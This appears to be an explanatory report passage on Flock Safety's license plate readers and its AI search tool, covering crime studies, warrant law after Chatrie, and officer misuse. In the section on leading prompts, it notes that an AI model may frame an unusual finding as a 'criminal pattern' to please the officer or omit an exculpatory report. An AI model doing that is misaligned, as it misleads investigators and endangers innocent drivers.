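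A reader can catch an invented detail by comparing each sentence with its source record. George Cheng, of Code Four, told Kresak that AI outputs should cite their sources and that an officer should take responsibility for whatever the software drafts. Cheng sells a product that works this way, but the advice is sound. Citations still need checking, because a sentence can cite a real report that doesn't support it.

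Omissions are harder to catch. If the model retrieves five reports and leaves out of its answer the one that gives the pickup's owner an alibi, every sentence in the answer may still be accurate and correctly cited. To catch this, the officer would have to look at everything the searches returned. Asking the same question several times would also help, because if answers based on the same records differ, at least one is incomplete or wrong.

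### Leading prompts

Chad Marlow's two example prompts show how an officer's wording could affect the tool's answer. The tool can answer no to "Do you see any criminal patterns", but "Find me criminal patterns" implies that some exist, so a model designed to be helpful may present the most unusual thing it finds as a criminal pattern.

In OS Investigate, the wording of a detective's question could also affect which searches the model runs. If a detective asks how a gray pickup is connected to three burglaries, the model may search only for the pickup near each house. Asking which vehicles were near all three houses would also show the other vehicles that fit. The answer to the first question could be accurate and still mislead, because 40 other vehicles may have the same connection.

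Prewritten prompts could reduce this problem if Flock words them neutrally and tests them, but a leading phrase in one could spread it to every customer. According to The Next Web, some critics fear that officers will mistake a weak match for an ordinary search result because it came from a prompt the company supplied.

Officers can also edit the prompts, and may keep editing them until something interesting appears. In the illustration, one pattern fitted 0.5 percent of innocent vehicles. If an officer tried 20 patterns and each fitted a different random 0.5 percent, about 4,800 innocent vehicles, or nearly 10 percent, would fit at least one. A report that mentioned only the last search would make the match look far more remarkable than it was.

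A department can test for this by shuffling the plates at random in a copy of its data, so that any pattern of movement in the copy is a coincidence. If "Find me criminal patterns" still produces a confident list of suspects, a similar list from the real data is weak evidence against the people on it.

### Officers who treat a lead as proof

Marthews also told Kresak that police have had no in-depth training in questioning an AI's findings about the worst offenders in their area, and that they probably won't spend long analyzing them. He offered no data on officers' behavior, but in one well-documented case, a police sergeant treated ordinary plate scans as proof even without an AI summary.

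On September 22, 2025, someone stole a package worth $25 or less from a doorstep in Bow Mar, Colorado. Five days later, Sergeant Jamie Milliman went to Chrisanna Elser's home in Denver with a summons. Flock's cameras had recorded her truck in Bow Mar between 11:52 a.m. and 12:09 p.m. on the day of the theft, according to The Colorado Sun (2025), which viewed her doorbell footage of the conversation. Milliman also told her that a video from the victim showed her taking the package, "One hundred percent. No doubt," but he refused to let her see it.

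Elser had been visiting her tailor, more than a quarter of a mile from the theft. She offered video from her truck's cameras, and Milliman told her to bring it to court. In a later phone call, he yelled at her when she said she had evidence that cleared her, as 404 Media's *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman* reports from body-camera footage.

She spent the next two weeks collecting her phone's location history, the truck's GPS records and the tailor's surveillance images. The victim's video, which she saw online, showed the thief running away without getting into a truck. Police withdrew the summons on October 15. The chief congratulated her on her evidence ("nicely done btw"), and town officials later said Milliman would be disciplined, according to The Colorado Sun.

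The cameras appear to have recorded the right truck at the right time, but Milliman drew the wrong conclusion. He also told Elser, as if it counted against her, that she had driven to the town about 20 times in the past month. Those trips made the scans weaker evidence, because a vehicle that is in town most days is more likely to be there during a crime by coincidence than one that visits once. OS Investigate's witness prompt ranks vehicles by how often they appear in a neighborhood, so it could put someone like Elser near the top.

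Police can also make lawful travel look suspicious. The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* describes an April 2025 case in Brown County, Wisconsin, where marijuana is illegal. Deputies used Flock to find a man with an outstanding warrant, then cited his repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, and a claimed smell of marijuana as grounds to search his car.

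The Institute for Justice analyzed 27 cases since 2018 in which fixed plate readers contributed to police stopping or arresting innocent people, and its list has grown to 37. About a third of the 27 involved a machine error. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed. In nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases, officers didn't discover the mistake until they had pointed guns at someone. The institute relied on news reports and court records, so it has probably missed many cases, particularly those that ended with a short stop and an apology.

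Roseville's rules required several checks, and 1,011 wrong alerts led to no stops, which shows that officers don't have to accept whatever the software gives them. But those checks worked because an officer could compare the plate number on the screen with the one on the car. Officers can't verify an "associate" or a suspicious pattern this way. For those, the department would need a different rule, such as requiring independent evidence of a connection to the crime before anyone visits the driver.

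### What plate readers do for crime and arrests

The largest study of fixed plate readers is a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams. They used the dates when 216 police agencies switched on their first cameras to compare those agencies' crime figures with those of agencies without cameras. In the first year with cameras, car theft fell about 11 percent relative to the comparison group, they write in City Journal. They say that group had 1,800 agencies, while the Reason Foundation says it had 3,108.

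Flock supplied the installation dates but didn't fund the research or shape its results, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). The design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison of one city, because the agencies started at different times. Other property crime didn't fall by as much, so a general drop in crime is an unlikely explanation.

Another explanation can't be fully ruled out. Mourtgos and Adams point out that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft. Such a push could reduce car theft without affecting other property crime, even if the cameras did little. They raise this possibility when discussing their second result, a rise of about 16 percent in car thefts that police cleared, because the rise began in the last months before the cameras went live.

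Police nationally cleared 8.2 percent of car thefts by arrest in 2023, so a 16 percent rise would bring the rate to only about 9.5 percent. The cameras had no detectable effect on the share of stolen cars that police recovered, although the typical recovery came about six hours sooner.

Earlier studies were smaller and had mixed results. Two randomized experiments more than a decade ago tested plate readers on patrol cars. One found no detectable effect on theft. The other, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), found more recoveries and arrests but no fall in theft, according to Mourtgos and Adams. These experiments isolate cause and effect better, but a few patrol cars with readers are very different from a fixed network that scans the same roads all day.

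*The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examines a network of nearly 100 fixed readers in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police solved more car thefts and robberies after the city installed the network, particularly where the cameras were concentrated. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after the study accounted for other differences between cases, so there may still have been a benefit too small for it to detect.

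Atlantic City, New Jersey, was a good place to test plate readers because it is on an island and police put readers on every road in and out. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes afterward, but no overall drop in violent crime. But the city started another crime-fighting program in the same month, and the study had no comparison city, as the Reason Foundation points out.

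Results can also depend on the method. In a 2017 study of roadblocks with plate readers in Buffalo, New York, a simple comparison showed less violent crime, but an analysis that adjusted for the seasons showed more.

Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) argues that the city's cameras haven't improved the share of crimes police solve. The collective's figures, reported in Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes*, show that Atlanta cleared 9.9 percent of car thefts in 2021, 3.9 percent in 2024 and 10.2 percent in 2025. A large network therefore doesn't guarantee a high clearance rate, but these figures can't show that the cameras failed. The low point came during a wave of thefts that exploited a weakness in Kia cars, and the rate might have fallen further without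 cameras.

Fixed plate readers probably reduce car theft somewhat and help police solve some cases. There is much less evidence that they reduce violent crime. This evidence doesn't cover OS Investigate's pattern searches. Plate readers are especially useful for car theft because the owner can tell police which plate to look for, while a pattern search starts without a known plate.

### Why a list of solved cases gives no success rate

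Flock's own figures are much larger. For *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), Flock Safety surveyed its police customers, and nearly 700 agencies responded. The company estimates that its technology assisted in 20 percent of the cases police cleared in those customers' areas and supported about a million investigations in 2025. It also estimates that it helped locate about 10,000 missing people (range 8,000 to 19,600).

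Many agencies don't track these outcomes, so the 20 percent figure relies on estimates from 307 agencies. Flock weighted the answers by each agency's number of cleared cases, which is better than a simple average but doesn't make the estimates themselves more accurate. The company checked that the agencies resembled its other customers in population size, but it reports no check on whether satisfied customers were more likely to reply. Flock calls its calculation of a million investigations "directional estimates."

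Company representatives have made broader claims than the survey supports. Langley said Flock "solved" a million crimes last year, but the company's own methodology undercuts that claim, according to CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year*. A spokesman, Josh Thomas, said on a WGBH program that Flock helps solve 20 to 25 percent of all reported crime in America. The survey's 20 percent refers to cleared cases in places that use Flock, where a little over 40 percent of the country's crime occurs. If police there clear fewer than half of reported crimes, the survey supports a national figure of less than 5 percent.

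In 2024, Flock claimed that it was instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported US crime. Flock employees did the study behind this claim, and two academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan, later said he would have done things "much differently." He found police departments' information too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics, 404 Media reports in *Researcher Who Oversaw Flock Surveillance Study Now Has Concerns About It*.

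"Assisted" is also a weaker word than it seems. In the survey, 42 percent of agencies said that Flock was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Flock says this broadly agrees with Mourtgos and Adams's study, but Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable rise in the share of stolen cars that police recovered. Both findings can be true if the cameras often help find cars that someone would have found anyway, sometimes a few hours later.

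According to *From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026), Flock launched a searchable collection in November 2026 of more than 3,000 cases in which police used its technology to find suspects, vehicles or missing people. A collection this large is good evidence that the technology can help with many kinds of case. The collection may also help detectives see how others solved similar crimes.

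The collection of 3,000 solved cases can't show how often the technology helps, because it contains only successes. The collection would be the same whether police ran 6,000 searches to solve those cases, which would make the technology remarkably effective, or 60 million, which would make it much less so. The Institute for Justice's list of 37 incidents has the opposite limitation, since it doesn't show how many stops went well.

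Police departments' own totals have the same gap. The City of Raleigh credits Flock with 176 leads in 2025, but doesn't say how many searches produced them or how many other leads were wrong.

A department could measure how well OS Investigate works by letting detectives use it on a randomly chosen half of new burglary cases, working the other half without it, and recording every search. After six months, it could compare the arrests that held up, the hours detectives spent, and the number of innocent people they investigated between the two halves.

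## Whether police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "unreasonable searches and seizures," and officers looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a judge or magistrate. To get one, they have to describe what they want to search and show probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence there. These rules apply only if the officers' actions count as a "search" under the amendment, and judges disagree about whether looking up stored plate scans counts as one.

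No court appears to have ruled on OS Investigate, which is still in testing. The most relevant rulings are about phone locations and ordinary plate lookups, and the most important ones date from 2026.

### From a radio beeper to a week of phone records

The older rule comes from *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which officers used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because a car on public roads is in plain view. The justices added that different principles might apply if police used "dragnet type law enforcement practices." Drivers cite that caveat when they challenge plate lookups, though judges who allow the lookups mostly rely on the holding.

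In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices agreed that police conducted a search when they attached a GPS device to a car and followed it remotely, even though the car was in public. Before GPS tracking, following someone for a long time cost so much that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording every trip they made.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to phones. Police had obtained phone company records showing which cell sites a robbery suspect's phone connected to, with about 101 connections a day. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy "in the whole of their physical movements." It also declined to apply the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily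 give to a business, such as a bank.

The justices called the *Carpenter* ruling narrow. They didn't decide whether police need a warrant to obtain less than a week of records, or records for every phone in an area. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* points out that the ruling left conventional cameras alone, and contrasts plate readers with the 127 days of phone records in the case. The contrast is only partly fair, because the Court held that obtaining even seven days of those records required a warrant.

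### The robbery in *Chatrie v. United States*

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the shorter period in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). On May 20, 2019, an armed man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and security footage indicated that he had approached from the church next door and seemed to be talking on a cell phone, but police couldn't identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to produce data on every phone within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery.

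The data came from Location History, an optional Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters. Google first gave police records without names for 19 users who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. Police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements inside and outside the circle. Police then picked three, and Google supplied their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

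On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, compared the data with the records in *Carpenter* and found three reasons to protect it at least as strongly:

- It was far more precise, and could even show which floor of a building a phone was on.
- Police could reconstruct the past movements of any user, or of everyone in a chosen place, with almost no effort.
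- Users treated the records as their own, consulting and editing them like a journal.

The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that one visit to a psychiatrist or a defense lawyer can be private. She also rejected the idea that protection begins only after police have learned a lot. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. And officers who pick two hours from a database that covers everything benefit from the whole database.

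She distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper was a crude device and partly because that surveillance stayed on public roads, while phones go into homes and doctors' offices. The second distinction helps Flock because its plate readers also stay on public roads.

The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant itself was valid, meaning whether police had shown probable cause and described the search precisely enough at each step. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled that at least the second and third steps failed, because officers chose whom to examine more closely without a judge's approval. She noted that they had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

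Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that this was a search, but for a different reason. He considered the location records Chatrie's property, since Google's agreement called them the user's information and let Chatrie edit or delete them. A driver has no such rights over a plate scan, so someone challenging Flock could make little use of Gorsuch's reasoning. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, predicted years of confusion about which other records police now need a warrant to get.

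Google has since moved Location History to users' own devices and says it can no longer answer these warrants, so the ruling will mainly affect other databases.

### Searches that begin with a place and a time

In both a geofence request and a pattern search, police know a place and a period but have no suspect, so they search a database for who was there. Nearly everyone they find will have had nothing to do with the crime. Kagan observed that location data would let police see who had attended a protest march as easily as who had been near a robbery. Plate readers on the surrounding streets could provide a similar but partial list.

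OS Investigate's witness search is broader than the Midlothian request in some ways. Google's first release covered one hour around a known robbery, while the witness search prompt covers 14 days by default and has no field for a crime. Google also withheld names until the third step, which gave someone outside the police department two chances to object. OS Investigate can reportedly give plates and owners' names in one answer.

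But a plate reader can't follow a driver indoors, and it records nothing between cameras. Police or their neighbors also usually own the cameras, so officers don't have to request the data from a company, as they did with Google. That makes the search easier, but a judge could conclude that police who look at their own photographs are not obtaining anything new.

The first rulings after *Chatrie* show how far judges might take the comparison. Court Watch's *Judge Rules Tower Dumps Search Inherently Unconstitutional* reports that in August 2026 Judge Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, refused to issue any warrants for tower dumps, in which police ask a phone company for records of every phone that used a cell tower during a certain period. He cited *Chatrie* 13 times and objected that most of the people in the records had merely been passing by.

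If other courts applied that reasoning to pattern searches, even a warrant would not make them lawful. Courts might instead allow warrants for searches tied to a particular crime, a few cameras and a short period. Even then, some of OS Investigate's prompts would be hard to use. For example, an officer who runs the search for frequent shoppers without a theft to investigate couldn't show a judge that the results would probably contain evidence of a crime.

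### How judges have ruled on plate readers

Before *Chatrie*, nearly every court that considered the question held that police could search plate-reader records without a warrant. Many cases involved few sightings. *N.D.Ohio*, a post on FourthAmendment.com, quotes a federal judge's list of earlier cases, including one with two images, one with three locations and one with about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks. A few involved far more, including one with 106 results over four and a half months and one in which a single Flock query returned the maximum of 2,500. The judge saw "a qualitative leap forward" in the case at hand and warned that such evidence was at risk without a warrant, but let prosecutors use it.

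Other judges who sided with the police were also uneasy. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question." In *United States v. Martin*, a 2024 case about Flock, a federal district judge in the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the search but limited the ruling to the technology as it existed at the time.

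Two drivers in Norfolk, Virginia, brought the most detailed challenge to a city's whole network. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), decided in January, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia examined 176 Flock cameras grouped in 75 places. Over four and a half months, the cameras had photographed one plaintiff's vehicle about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. On days with several sightings, consecutive sightings were on average 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart.

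The judge agreed that the drivers could sue over the collection of their scans even though police had never searched for their plates. But he ruled for the city. In his view, surveillance by plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but in Norfolk that point was "not today." He reasoned that cameras at fixed points on public roads don't track drivers constantly and so don't capture all of their movements (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). The drivers have appealed. Their lawyers can now cite *Chatrie*, which the Supreme Court decided five months after the Norfolk ruling.

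In September a federal court in California became the first known to apply *Chatrie* to Flock's cameras. In *United States v. Riley*, police investigating two kidnappings had queried the cameras of Culver City and Carson, and each query returned four photographs of the defendant's car. The judge held that this was not a Fourth Amendment search because the photographs couldn't produce an "all-encompassing record" of the defendant's whereabouts or reveal his personal associations. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, quotes the ruling in the magazine Reason.

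The first major ruling against a Flock lookup after *Chatrie* came on October 1. The case began in May 2026, when Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, followed a passing Mazda SUV only because it had California plates, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026). He ran the plate through Flock and got more than 50 records of the car's movements over a month, including a short trip to the California-Arizona border. Jacob Sullum reports in Reason that Alaniz typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the search, although he hadn't yet seen a violation.

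Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for following another car too closely. He gave her a warning, then told her that people who drove to California and back so quickly were usually trafficking drugs. When she wouldn't let him search the car, he kept her there until a police dog arrived. Officers then searched the car and found methamphetamine.

Judge Sara Hill excluded all evidence gathered after the Flock search began, calling the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance." She acknowledged that plate-reader data is less detailed than phone records, but found that plate readers become a constitutional problem when police can passively catalog people's whereabouts over a long period and use the record whenever convenient. She answered the argument about public roads by noting that phones also move through public places.

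Hill also found that Alaniz had unlawfully prolonged the stop, so if prosecutors appeal, a higher court could uphold Hill's decision to exclude the drugs without deciding whether the Flock lookup needed a warrant. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and three other federal courts in Oklahoma have reached the opposite conclusion on the warrant question.

A Flock spokesperson made the same point, saying the decision "goes against the overwhelming weight of authority" and would probably be appealed and overturned. The company is right about the number of earlier rulings, but most came before *Chatrie*, so the count is a weaker guide to how judges will rule from now on.

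In November a defendant in Alabama, charged with taking a minor across state lines for sexual activity, used Hill's reasoning to ask Judge Bill Lewis to exclude evidence from a plate-reader search. Lewis refused. According to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, Lewis found Hill unpersuasive and relied on the rule about public roads. He described a scan as a "snapshot" of a car at one moment, which exists only if the driver passes a camera. He also said he had to rule on the system as it was and could not speculate about Flock's future abilities.

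Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases suggest courts will find warrantless use unconstitutional. Sullum thinks the challengers are still unlikely to win, noting that the day after Hill's decision, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit that challenged San Jose's plate readers under the state constitution. Sullum's view fits the known trial-court results better, but appeals courts will matter more. In addition to the Norfolk appeal, a plate-reader case is before the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, which heard arguments in July and had not ruled by mid-September.

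### The whole database or one driver's results

The number of sightings doesn't explain the split. Norfolk keeps scans for 21 days, so at two or three photographs a day, each driver would have had about 42 to 63 sightings in the city's database at any time. Hill excluded evidence because of a little over 50 sightings in a month. But the deputy in her case had looked at those sightings, which came from several states, while nobody in Norfolk had searched for the plaintiffs.

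A deeper disagreement is over what a judge should measure. Hill looked mainly at the system, which records every vehicle that passes and lets an officer look up any of them later. Lewis and the judge in *Riley* looked mainly at what police had learned about one defendant. Kagan's opinion supports Hill's approach, since she wrote that what a search turns up can't make it lawful, and an officer running a plate doesn't know in advance whether Flock will return two scans or 200.

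The other side can fairly answer that Kagan was describing a database that covered nearly everything a phone user did, indoors and out. If plate readers can't produce anything close to that, the protection may never apply, however the officer uses them. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, which represents the Norfolk drivers, told Smalley that the factors in *Chatrie* fit plate readers "to a T," but that is too strong. Plate readers fit the second factor, effortless searches of the past, very well, but they reveal much less than phone records, and no driver uses Flock's scans as a journal. However, drivers don't really volunteer their plate numbers, because the law requires them to display plates.

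Courts could answer these factual questions differently for OS Investigate. The judge in *Riley* found no evidence that police could reconstruct people's movements in an area "with no real effort." In an OS Investigate case, a defense lawyer could offer Langley's statement to police chiefs that the tool can search every camera in a city in under a minute. The judge in Norfolk also said in a footnote that any extra features Flock sells to other customers were irrelevant to his decision, so a department can't treat his ruling as approval of the new tool.

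### Whether joining lawful records can create a search

Suppose police have nine scans of the retired teacher's pickup, which even Hill might consider too few to matter. OS Investigate adds her name, her relatives and an old case file. Police wrote the case file themselves and legally bought her address from a company. The simplest defense of the tool is that each lookup was lawful and remains lawful when software does all of them at once. Detectives have always combined facts from different files, and nobody has required a warrant for that.

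This defense is also workable. If combining two lawful lookups made them a search, officers would need to know how many sources are too many. Kagan criticized the government's proposed grace period for phone data because it would raise a similar question about how many hours or days are too many.

But the Court has already rejected the idea that combining lawfully gathered information is always lawful. In *Jones*, an officer could lawfully have watched the car pass from any street corner. Five justices still objected to a complete record of its trips, because it showed things that no single sighting did. Their reasoning concerned many records of one kind, and the Court hasn't said whether it also covers a few records of several kinds.

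The judge in *Riley* considered whether police could recreate the defendant's complete routes "in combination with information from other sources," and found that they couldn't. Joined records were therefore relevant in principle, although they made no difference in that case.

Joining plate scans with police records mainly explains sightings that police already have. A scan of the teacher's pickup near a cancer clinic is ambiguous, but much less so if the software also shows that she called an ambulance the week before or that her sister works there. Joining mostly doesn't fill in a driver's route. A 911 call or a home address may add another point, but a case file won't show where the pickup went between two cameras. Joining therefore does little to meet the test of "the whole of their physical movements," and much more to open what the justices in *Carpenter* called an "intimate window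 into a person's life."

The ranking of "associates" makes this harder for Flock to answer. The *Riley* judge relied partly on the scans having revealed nothing about the defendant's associations, and OS Investigate's ranking is meant to reveal them. The ranking may often be wrong, but police can conduct a search without finding what they were looking for.

*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) could help the Norfolk drivers make this argument. In that decision, the federal appeals court that will hear their case ruled against a program that photographed Baltimore from aircraft. People appeared only as dots, and police needed other information to identify them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia treated the decision as binding but still ruled for Norfolk.

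An appeals court ruling also gives some support to treating a search of stored data separately from its collection. The case involved emails and other messages that US intelligence agencies had collected without individual warrants. Lawfare reports that the court found it difficult to say whether searching those messages for information about an American might need a warrant, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the searches had been lawful. National security cases follow their own rules, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that lawfully holding a database doesn't settle what police may look up in it.

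Alito wrote in a footnote, as an objection to *Chatrie*, that companies have reasons to combine a customer's data from several services, which would make it harder to decide which records need a warrant. Flock's products combine records in this way for the police.

The argument that joining plate scans with police records is a Fourth Amendment search is strongest when police start without a suspect, look for a pattern across weeks of scans, and get back names and relationships. It is weakest when an officer checks one known plate against the department's own case files. A court could easily require a warrant for the pattern search but not for the plate check, and OS Investigate can reportedly do both from the same text box.

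### State limits and the risk of losing evidence

State law can restrict these searches even if the Fourth Amendment doesn't. Since July 2025, Virginia has limited Norfolk's general retention period to 21 days, down from 30, and allowed the city's police to share Flock data only with other agencies in the state. Both limits reduce what a tool like OS Investigate could join, though neither is specifically about joined records. A pattern search could cover three weeks at most, and a detective in another state couldn't include Norfolk's scans. However, the retention limit doesn't cover scans that police have already downloaded, for instance into a case file.

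State constitutions have helped challengers less so far. Besides the San Jose dismissal, Flock Safety cites *State v. Simonson*, in which a Washington appeals court rejected a comparison between the company's plate readers and phone tracking.

A driver who proves that a search was unconstitutional may still not get the evidence excluded. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the geofence warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but let prosecutors use the data because officers had reasonably relied on the warrant. The Supreme Court left that part of the case to the appeals court. A deputy who never asked for a warrant, like Alaniz, can't argue that they relied on one.

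A police department testing OS Investigate therefore has a practical reason to seek warrants before the law is settled. For a pattern search after a shooting, officers could get a warrant limited to the relevant cameras and hours, which prosecutors could cite in defending the search if an appeals court later sides with Hill. In an emergency, such as a kidnapping in progress, officers could still search before getting a warrant, since the justices in *Chatrie* kept the existing exception for urgent cases.

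## Limits on searches and checks on officers

Police seldom get a warrant before searching plate scans, so the main protections against misuse are limits in the software and supervisors who check what officers did. Flock tightened some of these protections in August 2026, after a newspaper investigation showed how officers had got around them.

### Officers who searched for people they knew

The Washington Post counted at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet, according to the Post's investigation, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026).

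Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. Bakely says she asked mechanics three times to check her car for trackers. Steffman eventually told her he had used Flock, but she only learned how many times from Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles police search logs obtained through public records requests. A judge denied her a restraining order because she couldn't prove ongoing abuse. State investigators arrested Steffman in November 2025 on charges that included stalking, and he died before trial.

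Wisconsin prosecutors charged an officer who allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. According to the criminal complaint, he admitted labeling his searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty.

The Post confirmed more than a dozen further cases within about a week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents, but it also covers wrongful stops and misuse by people outside the police.

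Flock says it has 140,000 active users, so 46 known cases of misuse would be about one user in 3,000, but that counts only the misuse somebody discovered. In Joplin, Missouri, a campaign group found that 85 percent of logged searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs," which is too little for a supervisor to judge whether a search was proper. The group also found that officers had linked less than 3 percent of all logged searches to a criminal case.

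### What Flock announced on August 13

Flock's chief executive used to resist tighter controls. "I don't think it's our job to police the police," he told Forbes in 2025. After the Post's report, he said he had hoped local lawmakers would make Flock's optional protections mandatory, but they hadn't. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) sets out the new rules. The last column of the table is analysis, since Flock has published no tests of these safeguards on pattern searches.

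| Safeguard | Deadline | Who has to enforce it | Likely effect on a pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day default for keeping scans | Now the default for new police customers | The department or council, which can choose a longer period | Shortens the period covered, but still returns everyone who fits within it |
| Audit Assistance, which flags unusual activity | End of 2026 | Flock's software flags it, and a department administrator reviews it | Uncertain, because the published warning signs suit plate searches |
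| Automatic lockout after unusual activity | No date given | Flock suspends access, and the administrator reviews the case | Depends on the same warning signs |
| A case code for every police search | End of 2026, with an exception for emergencies | Flock requires the code, and supervisors check it | Could block searches that don't start from a crime |
| Limits on the offenses for which outside agencies can search | No date given | The agency that owns the cameras | Depends on the outside officer choosing the offense honestly |

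The lockout is the least certain of these. Langley wrote that Flock "will institute" it, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the company was still considering it. A buyer should ask Flock when the lockout will take effect.

### Case codes and typed reasons

The case code is probably the most useful of the new rules. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that officers will have to enter a code from their department's records system before a search runs. Flock has offered this as an option since July 2025. Langley told Engadget that Flock "got this one wrong" by not requiring codes earlier, according to The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days*.

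A required code could matter even more for OS Investigate than for plate lookups, because an officer who is just curious about vehicles that visited three shops in three days has no case to cite.

Chad Marlow of the ACLU expects the requirement to fail because earlier ones did. In June 2025 Flock introduced a tool that was supposed to block searches for forbidden purposes, but officers found that it accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason, Marlow writes. In his view, the menu that later replaced the text box only let officers pick from a list of acceptable reasons, whether or not the reason was true.

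Marlow is right that a field that accepts any text won't stop anyone from running a search. But a supervisor can check a case number more easily than a reason, by looking it up. His ACLU colleague Jay Stanley told the Post that requiring one would "make lying harder and detection easier" in a well-managed department.

OS Investigate could make that check automatic, since it can already search case files. Before running a search, the software could confirm that the case exists, that the officer is working on it and that the place and dates match. Langley didn't promise any of this in the announcement. The version WIRED reconstructed prompts officers for a reason but doesn't seem to require any particular length or detail, according to Gizmodo.

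A genuine case number doesn't justify every search. A detective investigating a real robbery could still look through two weeks of a neighborhood's traffic. A department could require a supervisor's approval for any search that covers more than a day or returns more than, say, 20 people.

### Blocked words and warnings

TechRadar reported in September that the search interface police already use blocks some terms related to race, ethnicity and religion. It also displays notices that AI can make mistakes, that officers are responsible for their searches, and that Flock records every query. OS Investigate may not have these features.

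Blocking words makes sense when an officer types a description of a person. It is much less effective for a search by location, because an officer can search the streets around a church on Sunday morning without mentioning religion. A reviewer would have to look at the location, the time and the crime under investigation.

The warning about mistakes is of limited use because, as TechRadar points out, officers have no real way to spot inaccurate information or judge how inaccurate it might be.

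### Who reviews the searches

Audit Assistance, which Flock launched in April 2026, looks for searches outside "an agency's typical usage," according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). Known warning signs include repeated searches for one plate, bursts of searches in the middle of the night and searches by off-duty officers. Flock won't disclose the full criteria, saying that would help people avoid detection.

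Police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees in August after the tool's audit function revealed searches for friends and family, and Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged signs of misconduct. Langley responded to the Post's investigation by saying that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power."

But Marlow points out that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, outsiders can't tell whether the tool catches 95 percent of them or 5 percent. He wants an independent evaluation. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project says the tool shouldn't replace human audits until there is evidence that it works.

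Comparing officers with their own department could also hide widespread misuse. The city of Niceville, Florida, fired an officer over 192 improper searches. The officer said that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system, but the police chief said an audit had found only one offender. If the officer were right, the department's typical usage would include improper searches.

The known warning signs don't suit pattern searches well, because an on-duty officer could get 40 people's details from one request without entering a plate. A department that has just started using OS Investigate also has no typical usage to compare searches with. Flock could add more suitable signs, such as how many people a search returns and whose records the officer then opens.

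A person still has to review each flagged search. In some towns the Flock administrator is the police chief, and some of the officers in the Post's cases were chiefs. Bakely asked, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Langley said he hoped mayors and city managers would push for regular audits or supervision by outside law enforcement.

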